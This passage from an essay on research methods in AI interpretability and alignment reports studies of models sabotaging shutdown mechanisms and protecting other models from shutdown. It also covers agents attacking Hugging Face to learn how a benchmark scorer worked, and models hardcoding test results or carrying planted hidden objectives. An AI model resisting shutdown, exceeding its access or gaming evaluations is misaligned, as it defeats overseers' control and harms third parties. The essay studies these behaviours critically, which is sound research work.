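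Such explanations are easy to give after the fact. If the models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, a supporter could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean well. The theory makes a sharper prediction if someone supplies numbers first. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the characters a model might simulate is malicious, and that malicious characters are 20 times as likely as others to write this code. After seeing the code, the probability of a malicious character is about 2%. The theory then predicts more malicious behaviour than before, but not that it will become usual. With the bird names, the opposite result would have been harder to explain, since archaic names are surely more typical of nineteenth-century writers than of modern ones.

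Inoculation prompting provides better evidence because it is an intervention. Researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the user's request to ask explicitly for insecure code. The model did not become broadly misaligned. If the code itself caused the misalignment, changing the request should have made little difference. The result fits the persona explanation better, because a character who writes insecure code on request may simply be helpful.

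A less interesting explanation is that the model learned to misbehave only when the prompt contains the added request. To test this, a researcher could add a meaningless phrase to the training prompts instead. If the phrase works as well as the request, the request's meaning probably doesn't matter.

The behavioural evidence is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. These anecdotes fit any theory in which models imitate human text.

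Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the network. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pre-trained model usually work well on the post-trained version, and a direction in activation space that separates Assistant-like characters from others exists before post-training. But Marks and colleagues warn that representations from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those learned in post-training, in which case researchers would find more of them even if both kinds were common.

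### What would count against it

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike that of any person or character would be evidence against the theory. They discuss some apparent examples. Language models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-nonsense can make them comply with harmful requests. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself.

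The paper attributes such cases to limited abilities or "bugs" in the underlying network, which then fails to portray the Assistant correctly. This is plausible for simple mistakes, but researchers could use it to explain away almost any failure. They should decide beforehand which failures count as limits of ability. They could check, for example, whether the model makes the same mistake when it plays other characters.

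A useful criterion from the paper is whether the output serves some purpose other than portraying a character. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better, but either way the line is an attempt to portray the character. If the writer had chosen the digits to send a coded message, the line would serve another purpose.

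Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their theory covers. They especially want to know whether all of its goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant persona, and they describe several rival accounts.

| Account | Source of goals | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters | Someone who understands the Assistant can predict the system, apart from errors and simple filters |
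| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between characters | Each passage fits some character, but the switches serve a goal from training, such as keeping users engaged |
| Actor | Another character, who is playing the Assistant | Departures from the Assistant's behaviour fit someone else's human-like motives |
| Narrative | The story that the text seems to belong to | The Assistant may change as a plot requires, without planning to |
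| Shoggoth (named after a fictional monster) | The network itself | Goals may resemble no character's, and may override the Assistant in unfamiliar situations |

An experiment with coin tosses shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. The text described a user who would toss a coin to decide between calculating a probability with dice and writing a script for poisoning a city's water, and it stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads", which meant the dice task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the harmless task, while its pre-trained version typically gave both outcomes about the same probability.

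The model was completing the user's words, not the Assistant's. On the operating-system account, the Assistant's traits carry over into other text. On the narrative account, the model predicts a story in which things go the way the Assistant would like. On the shoggoth account, the network has preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues conclude that observations like this one don't strongly favour any account.

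Other tests could be more decisive. In an example from the paper's appendix, developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might portray Alice, who knows about the Games and lies, or it might switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Both would give the same answer, but only Alice would be lying. A researcher could ask in the same message about an unrelated event from 2023. Alice would know about it and Bob would not, unless the model switched characters again between the two answers.

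The theory may also become less accurate over time. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to acquire goals that don't belong to any character. They say they have not "intuitively found" the theory to be a weaker guide during 2025, when post-training increased a lot, but they don't report a measurement.

### The "toxic persona" feature

The persona selection model would have more support if researchers could find a persona inside a network and show that it controls behaviour. Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

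Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after the training that made it misaligned, and found a group of features that had become more active. When they steered the original model with each of these features, feature 10 was the most effective at making it misaligned. Steering with this feature could also suppress misaligned behaviour in the retrained models.

The researchers named the feature the "toxic persona" after looking at several kinds of evidence. The pre-training documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among prompts designed to make a model break its rules, the feature activated most on those that tried to give the Assistant a different character. The researchers also read what the model wrote when they used the feature to steer it.

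The steering results are good evidence that the feature affects misaligned behaviour. But the team picked it from many candidates because its effect was the largest, so part of the measured effect may be due to chance. Measuring the effect in retrained models that were not used in the selection would give a fairer estimate.

Wang and colleagues argue that the "toxic persona" feature represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait, because it keeps appearing in situations that involve distinct characters. The name "toxic speech" would fit much of the same evidence. A researcher could test the two names on cases that fit only one of them, such as a list of insults with no speaker and a polite conversation with a villain. The feature should be more active on the list if it represents toxic speech, and more active on the conversation if it represents a toxic persona.

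### Models that resisted shutdown

Researchers at two organisations have tested rival motives for the same behaviour. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 and two other OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs.

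One explanation for a model resisting shutdown is self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) proposed instead that the model had two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. In a similar environment, the model had to collect problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end, so a shutdown would prevent it from finishing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite a warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its task, or at least save its progress.

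The team then changed the prompt and ran each version 1,000 times. The table compares what three simple motives predict with how often Gemini complied.

| Condition | Preserving itself | Finishing the task at any cost | Unclear priorities | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | Resist | Resist | Often resist | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with a shutdown | Resist | Resist | Sometimes resist | 84% |
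| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | Resist | Resist | Comply | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | Resist more | Resist | Comply | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | Resist | Comply | Comply | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to submit early or save work. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. But where compliance was 84%, some failures were more serious, such as attempts to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

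The results are strong evidence against a powerful drive for self-preservation in this setting. A run of 1,000 successes is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. A weak preference for survival that clear instructions override would also fit the results.

The team wrote the successful instructions after reading Gemini's failures. They also told the model to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Gemini's perfect score is therefore partly the result of fitting the instructions to its earlier failures. To check this, the team gave the same instructions to o3 and o4-mini, and each complied in all 500 of its runs. These results are better evidence than Gemini's score because the test could have failed.

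The explanation doesn't cover every model. Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Both the wording and the position of the instruction affected whether models obeyed it. They obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, even though developers usually put standing instructions there.

One of Palisade's prompts said that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 97% of the time with the stricter prompting, up from 93% before. Ambiguous instructions are therefore a poor explanation for the resistance, but a drive to finish the task would explain it as well as self-preservation would. To tell these two motives apart, researchers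 would have to shut Grok 4 down after it had finished the task, a control that Google DeepMind ran only on Gemini, o3 and o4-mini.

Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its environment and found them less effective than its own prompts. It concluded that this environment can't measure a mild preference for survival because small changes in wording affect the models too much. Gemini may also have doubted that the threat was real. In its reasoning, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs without the warning and 89% of the non-compliant runs with it.

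A commenter on the post objected that obeying a clear order doesn't show that ambiguity caused the earlier resistance. The commenter suggested that the model may have reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, but given this less weight than an explicit instruction. One of the post's authors replied that reasoning about a particular task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the results give no evidence of such a tendency. A commenter on Palisade's first report doubted that the two are sharply distinct.

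This part of the dispute is about how to categorise motives. Both sides could agree on how Gemini behaves in all five conditions and still disagree about whether to call it self-preservation, but they would predict different behaviour in new situations. If the model preserves itself for the sake of its tasks, resistance should return whenever it has a goal and the prompt doesn't anticipate the conflict between that goal and shutdown. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, suggests testing whether resistance returns under Google DeepMind's clearer instructions when the stakes are higher or the shutdown looks like a system fault.

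### The comparison with ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) makes a broader criticism of research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't share. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some people took this for a new compound word, but Washoe may have been naming the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace, who led a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied video recordings and found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

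Summerfield and colleagues see three of the same weaknesses in research on scheming. Researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, rely too much on anecdotes and description, and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. The criticism applies to some of the evidence for the persona selection model, such as the blazer, and to studies in which researchers find a goal that the prompt supplied.

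Other work answers parts of this criticism. The shutdown studies rest on thousands of runs and several prompts, so the complaint about anecdotes applies less to them. On human traits, Marks and colleagues distinguish between the network and the character it portrays. They think it is reasonable to discuss what the Assistant believes or wants, as readers do with characters in a novel, if this helps predict its behaviour. This is a good defence of the vocabulary when the predictions succeed, but it doesn't excuse leaving them untested.

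The commenter who criticised Google DeepMind's post would probably say that the dispute over inner motives matters less than whether models reason their way to actions people don't want. Google DeepMind accepts that ambiguous instructions could lead to harm, but regards this as a risk of accidents rather than evidence that a model has its own agenda.

Recent results also bear on whether prompts create the behaviour. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once it removed language that stressed the importance of the goal. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect another AI from shutdown. One of the researchers said their prompts contained no such language. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials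 when it had a history of good interactions with the other model.

That rate is far too high to dismiss the behaviour as anecdotal, but it doesn't establish a motive. A prompt that describes a friendly history may suggest a story about loyalty even if it doesn't mention a goal. To attribute the behaviour to concern for other AI models, a researcher would need to know what happens when a useful database is at risk rather than another model, or when the history is neutral.

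### Which motive led agents to attack Hugging Face

After an incident, a researcher may have only the transcripts, whereas in an experiment she can change the prompt. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were supposed to be working on tasks from ExploitGym, some of which were impossible. In this benchmark, an agent has to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular software vulnerability.

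Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, considers whether the agents wanted to steal solutions or to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and concludes that they mainly wanted to learn about the scorer.

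Part of the evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack when recruitment peaked. The investigators had other AI agents tag every reason that appeared in each transcript. The report, which Redwood Research also published, gives these counts.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
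| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These tags hardly separate the two leading motives, because almost every agent has both. The average agent has between three and four tags. When the AI analysts had to name one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The report says the two were often hard to tell apart, because records of other attempts could reveal either.

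What the agents already knew is more persuasive evidence. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little reason to steal flags. Many were also confident that their task had no legitimate solution. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so information about the scorer would be much more useful to them than an answer. OpenAI ran no such check, but an explanation by motives depends on what the agents believed.

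The conclusion is still fitted to the transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to check the motive tags in detail. The AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and they often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. The investigators also couldn't run new tests on the model behind the other 95% because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

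If someone could rerun the agents, they could test the motive by giving some of them the scorer's source code at the start. Those agents should lose most of their interest in Hugging Face if they wanted the scorer, but keep it if they wanted solutions. The rerun should also vary whether other agents give them assignments. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have joined mainly because another agent asked.

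### Safeguards

A commenter on Palisade's first report asked for a fuller breakdown of the possible drives behind the models' behaviour. Like any list of candidate explanations, a list of rival motives needs safeguards such as probabilities stated in advance and a "none of these" option. The researcher should also include a rule with no goal, such as "edits whatever file the error message names", and state how competent she assumes the model to be.

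She then needs prompts for which the motives predict different behaviour. In the test-editing case, both "wants a pass" and "wants to please the user" predict an edit when the user asks for passing tests. If the user adds that they would rather hear about a faulty test than see it pass, a model that wants to please should report the fault, while one that wants a pass should still edit the test. It is better to try several wordings of each prompt, because the shutdown studies show how much wording can affect the results.

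If people or language models have to judge motives from transcripts, they should do so blind. Researchers should remove anything that reveals the experimental condition or their favoured hypothesis, and shuffle together transcripts from different conditions. They can also have one group of judges read only the model's actions and another read its reasoning as well. If the two groups disagree, the conclusion depends on taking the reasoning at face value.

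The researcher should also correct the agreement between judges for chance. Suppose two judges agree on 85% of transcripts, and each chooses "wants a pass" for 80% and "wants to please" for the rest. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which is a much weaker result than 85% agreement seems to be.

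Control conditions show whether the proposed motive is needed to explain the behaviour. Google DeepMind removed the conflict between the task and the shutdown by moving the shutdown to the end of the task. A researcher can also keep the conflict but remove the threat to the model's survival, for example by having the next command end the maths task without shutting the model down. If the model interferes just as often, its own survival probably has little to do with it. To check that a clearer instruction works because of its meaning, the researcher can compare it with an equally long and emphatic instruction about something else.

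## Predicting new cases and reporting the choices made

Controls and blind judges protect a result only if the researcher would have reported it whatever the outcome. Researchers often try several analyses before one works, and readers may see only the last one.

Suppose a researcher looks for signs that a coding model recognises contradictory tests. The network has 12 layers, and she summarises each layer's activations by 10 components, so she checks 120 components for a correlation with her labels. At the 5% threshold, about 6 will pass even if none has anything to do with contradictions. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is:

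1 − 0.95¹²⁰ = 0.998

Components in neighbouring layers are often correlated, which can lower this probability, but the expected number of false findings is still 6. If she publishes one of them without mentioning the other 119 tests, it will look to readers like an ordinary significant result. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a similar search over the layers and components of a random BERT produced the false correlations.

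The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 120, or about 0.00042. This keeps the probability of any false finding at 5% or less, even when the tests are correlated. But it works only if the researcher knows how many tests to count, and she doesn't if she revised her categories after seeing the data.

Suppose she has 100 transcripts, half with a high value on some component and half with a low one, and the component has nothing to do with contradictions. In 60 transcripts, it is obvious whether the test is contradictory, and her labels match the component in 30 of them, as expected by chance. The other 40 are borderline. If she looks at the component's value first and labels every borderline case to match it, her labels will match in 70 of the 100. The probability of a result at least that far from 50 by chance is about 0.00008, which is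 well below the threshold for 120 statistical tests. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this problem, because she ran only one.

The researcher may not have meant to cheat. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) uses the statisticians Gelman and Loken's phrase "garden of forking paths" for research in which people make decisions implicitly, guided by common sense and their data. Each decision may be reasonable, but different data would have led to different decisions.

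Psychology and neuroscience have already faced this problem. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) argued in *False-Positive Psychology* that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data lets researchers present anything as significant. Even four yes-or-no choices, such as whether to drop outliers, produce 16 possible analyses. If each analysis had a 5% chance of a false positive and all were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

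In a brain-imaging study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), different research groups analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results. Even if each group reported its analysis fully, a reader who saw only one report would not know how much the result depended on that group's choices. An interpretability researcher can check how much her own result depends on her choices by repeating the analysis with other defensible settings, or by asking a second team to analyse the same activations.

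### Exploring first and predicting afterwards

The usual remedy for undisclosed flexibility is preregistration, which means writing down the hypotheses and the analysis before seeing the data that will test them. In the test-editing case, the researcher could proceed as follows.

1. She divides her transcripts by coding project, explores those from 30 projects, and leaves the other 20 projects unopened. If she divided them by transcript instead, a probe could recognise projects it had already seen.
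2. She fixes the category. For example, a test is contradictory if no program could pass all of its checks.
3. She fixes the map and the score, including the layer, the type of probe and the treatment of borderline cases.
4. She writes down her predictions and what would refute them. She might predict that removing the probe's direction will lower the rate of test edits by at least 20 percentage points. She would count a drop of less than 10 points as a refutation and anything in between as inconclusive. The rival explanation, that the model edits whatever file the error message names, predicts no drop.
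5. She opens the other 20 projects and runs the experiment once. If about half of the runs contain an edit, 800 runs in each condition give a margin of error of about 5 points, which is small enough to separate a drop of 20 points from one of less than 10.

If the prediction fails and she revises the explanation, she needs new data to test it, because she has now seen those 20 projects. If she plans to test on a new version of the model, she should decide in step 4 whether she may retrain the probe. Success with a retrained probe supports the claim that the new version also represents the category, but not that the old direction still works.

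Language models make it easy to run an entire study, adjust it, and only then register it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) addresses this with a template that requires researchers to disclose how many versions of a prompt they explored, which models they tested during development, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. They must also name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it.

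"Preregistered" can mean different things. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, states that it means files with timestamps in the project's own repository, not an independent registry, so readers have to trust the researchers about the dates. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares representations across models, counts a prediction as frozen only if the researchers computed it from single models before scoring any of the new models against each other. For some experiments, it fixes a tolerance in advance, counts how many pairs of training runs fall within it, and bases the decision on a 95% lower bound for the true share. If all of 10 pairs fell within the tolerance, that bound would be only 74%. Raising the bound to 95% would take 59 pairs, all within the tolerance.

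Some direct evidence suggests that preregistration changes results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) tried an adapted form of it with researchers who build predictive models, and concluded that several participants might otherwise have reported biased estimates of how well their models would perform on new data. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that didn't preregister would provide.

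### How registered predictions came out

Preregistration has been slow to reach research on language models. *Preregistering NLP Research* found in 2021 that the term hardly appeared in the field's main archive of papers. Some recent studies have used preregistration, and Li and Sreedhar (2026) provide the most complete record in *Natural Ungrokking*. Their study is more about training than internal mechanisms, but it shows how to report honestly how predictions turned out.

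Li and Sreedhar studied small language models that learn a rule and then lose it. For example, the next pronoun after "Sue cried because" should be "she". One model trained on web text followed this rule on 94% of test items early in training, but on almost none by the end. Li and Sreedhar proposed that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough. They committed each threshold and prediction to version control before reading the relevant data. The table combines their groups of predictions under simpler headings.

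| Subject of the prediction | Passed | Failed | Could not be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules survive in two sets of training text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| How much support a rule needs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Destroying a rule by editing the training text | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Restoring a lost rule | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The model's margin of preference for the rule | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Other models and other test sentences | 5 | 2 | 0 |
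| Pilot on the amount of data alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Of the 34 predictions Li and Sreedhar could score, 65% passed. They were good at predicting which rules would survive but poor at predicting where the threshold lay. One prediction about public models missed its registered threshold by 0.008, and a researcher who hadn't registered one might have counted the prediction as a success. Li and Sreedhar had also named results that would refute their claims in seven of the groups, and two of these results occurred.

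The column for unscorable predictions needs as much scrutiny as the failures, because researchers could hide bad results there. Li and Sreedhar also registered their grounds for exclusion, such as an edit to the training text that damaged unrelated abilities. In one case, this rule excluded a result that would have counted in their favour. They have also set aside random seeds for a replication and have not yet looked at them.

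Other papers have registered less. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested a new scorer for neuron labels on 40 neurons, then registered an extension to 400 and wrote out three possible conclusions in advance. The new scorer's correlations were significantly higher than those published for GPT-4. The paper also lists its deviations from the plan, including a set of text excerpts that the researchers built and discarded before scoring. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical standards before analysing small transformers, and credits three of its most useful results to claims clearly failing those standards. Without the standards, the researchers could easily have weakened each claim until it fitted.

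These are too few studies to estimate how often predictions about mechanisms succeed, and researchers who register predictions may differ from those who don't.

### A successful prediction with the wrong mechanism

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's activations on familiar inputs can be used to predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules gave the right answer on all the training data. One required equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also required them to nest properly. A string such as ")(" satisfies only the first rule, and the training data contained no strings like it. Every model scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so the scores didn't show which rule a model had learned.

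The researchers then looked at the models' attention heads on familiar strings. Some heads reliably distinguished the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, which is what someone checking for proper nesting would look for. Models with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. They found a similar pattern in 79 models that turn English statements into questions.

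The researchers tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with one type of head then followed the rule less often on the new strings, as expected. Models with another type followed it more often, which suggests that this second type had made models follow the rule less often, even though it had predicted that they would follow it.

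This validates the claim that such heads tend to accompany the nesting rule, but not the claim that they implement it. The measured effect of the intervention also depends on the inputs. On familiar strings, evening out the attention reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and these effects were only weakly correlated with the effects on new strings (0.24). A researcher who ablated heads only on familiar strings might have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

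The method also depends on having many models to compare. A developer trying to explain a single large model can't check whether an attention pattern occurs together with a behaviour across hundreds of similar models.

### Networks with a known mechanism

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. They can find out by testing the method on systems whose design they know.

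Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers for this purpose. For 85 of them, they started with a short program that a tool called Tracr compiles directly into a network's weights. Compiled networks look unnatural, with most of their weights at zero, so the team trained new ones to carry out the same steps. The training used interchange interventions and rewarded two things:

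- Swapping a part that belongs to the circuit changes the output as the program predicts.
- Swapping a part outside the circuit leaves the output unchanged.

Without the second condition, parts outside the intended circuit still influenced the output. The team trained the 16 networks in its main evaluation until both conditions held for every swap in the validation data. The 86th network contains a simplified circuit for the indirect-object task.

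The team then compared five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. If one score from each method were picked at random, ACDC's would be better about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that people had found by hand, had not established which of the two was better. The team could not distinguish ACDC's performance from that of a version of edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients.

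Even a known circuit can be an imperfect standard for judging methods. When Gupta and colleagues set parts outside the circuit to zero instead of swapping them, some of those parts affected the output. They say this may mean that the circuits aren't entirely true, though many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable. The networks also had very small gradients, possibly because of how the team trained them, which may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

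In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a program to find circuits, using an extended version of the benchmark. They tried 46 configurations, chose one by cross-validation on 25 cases, and tested it on 16 others. For the median case, the program ranked a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it about 95% of the time. Because they reported all 46 configurations and kept the test cases separate, readers can judge how much the search could have inflated this figure. The paper's main idea was to let the program share information between connections, but removing this ability lowered the figure only to about 93%.

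Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case test, reasoning that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large ones. That is reasonable if the method is at fault, but a peculiarity of the benchmark, such as the small gradients, may also cause a failure. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence about large networks than failure is, because each benchmark network does only one task. Bayat Makou and colleagues also report concerns in the field that results on synthetic networks may not transfer to naturally trained ones. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to the benchmark, since they know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real models.

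### Audits with a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, investigators try to find a behaviour that someone has secretly trained into a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes one that Anthropic ran in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated). With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. More data is hard to collect because people who know the answer can't play again.

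Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each one in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation by listing ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if another language model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour.

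| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that sets up varied conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
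| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations helped on one group of models, those trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confessing. Five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on this group, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger training against confessing, these tools reduced success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest.

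One of the planted behaviours resembles the test-editing case. When given an impossible programming problem, the model hardcodes the expected test results and presents this as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a relevant clue, but the agents kept asking generic questions about code and missed the behaviour, which suggests that finding evidence is easier than thinking of the right hypothesis.

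The paper's best example for sparse autoencoders is a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. However, the team had used this model and 11 others to develop its tools, so fitting may explain part of the improvement. All 12 had received the weaker training against confessing, which might also help explain why the tools did worse on the other models.

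Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. An undesirable behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. They also found that results on one group of models often did not hold for another, so there is little reason to expect the percentages to apply to natural behaviours.

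Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. This matters for an auditor who doesn't know whether a model has one. With ten guesses, the agent could also be right by luck. Scoring each list against the behaviours planted in the other models would help check this. If the lists often matched those too, the success rates would partly reflect generic guesses.

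### Whether usefulness is enough

A pragmatist might say that none of this is necessary if an explanation helps with a real task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was moving towards this view, measuring progress by performance on safety-related tasks. This approach is attractive because researchers can fail at a safety task, whereas they may never put a plausible explanation of a circuit to a test it could fail.

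*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a test of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no null model or estimate of uncertainty. Such a test also needs a simple baseline. In the AuditBench example, an autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 to 8 runs out of 16, which looks very useful without a baseline. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when a second model wrote openings for the target's answers, a method that requires no access to activations.

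Success on a task is also weak evidence that the explanation is true. The attention heads that worked against the nesting rule were still useful for predicting it. Conversely, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that several methods could not correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect.

Yogesh objects to the pragmatic approach in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. He thinks researchers who use interpretability tools but judge them by performance on a task will end up with neither understanding nor the best performance. Working with activations takes extra effort, and the results still have to compete with those of methods that avoid it. He expects that over time only research that improves the metric will survive, even if other work would have taught people more about the model.

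This warning about incentives is fair, but baselines are still needed when a researcher claims that her method is useful. If she claims instead to have understood a mechanism, her explanation has to make predictions that rival explanations don't, but she doesn't have to beat simpler methods at a practical task. For someone who only wants the tool to work, usefulness is enough validation for the kinds of cases where it has been compared with alternatives.

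### What exploratory and post-hoc work may claim

Strict rules about prediction could discourage exploration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), written as a dialogue, raises the concern that if preregistered studies seem more trustworthy or get published more easily, supervisors will steer students towards testing existing ideas rather than looking for new ones.

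Preregistration could discourage exploration, but it doesn't have to. *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) notes that researchers may still explore their data after completing the registered analysis, and often should. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not apply its framework to work meant to generate hypotheses. Researchers learned much of what to look for in networks because someone noticed something unexpected, and they can't register predictions about features they haven't yet imagined.

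Researchers doing exploratory work may claim that a pattern exists in the data they examined, and that it suggests a particular explanation. The researcher in the test-editing case could usefully report that, after she had revised her definition of a contradiction twice, one component out of 120 separated contradictory tests from consistent ones in her 30 projects. She shouldn't give this result a p-value as if she had planned the comparison in advance, or say how often the pattern will occur elsewhere.

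In this field, "post-hoc" can also mean that researchers explain a model after training it instead of building it to be understandable. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that such explanations can produce scientific knowledge even when they only approximate the model. Scientists often learn from simplified models, and people can be justified in relying on a process with a good record even if they can't follow every step. But Oh says researchers must acknowledge that the explanation is an approximation and test what it suggests.

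The defence is strongest when the explanation is about the world. If a model predicts a disease and an explanation points to a particular protein, biologists can study the protein, and their results will count whether or not the explanation described the model accurately. Oh limits the argument to supervised models used for science and explicitly excludes generative ones. An explanation of why a language model edited a test is about the model itself, so researchers can check it only against the model.

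### A reporting list

Checklists already exist for related fields. *Interpretability without actionability* includes a completed copy of TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for prediction models in medicine, with the section and page where readers can find each item. Its items cover matters such as the source of the data and the sample size, but none asks how many categories or layers the researchers tried. A reviewer of an interpretability paper could ask these questions:

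1. Does the paper claim that a category is readable from the activations, that it affects the output, or that it explains the behaviour, and does the experiment test that claim?
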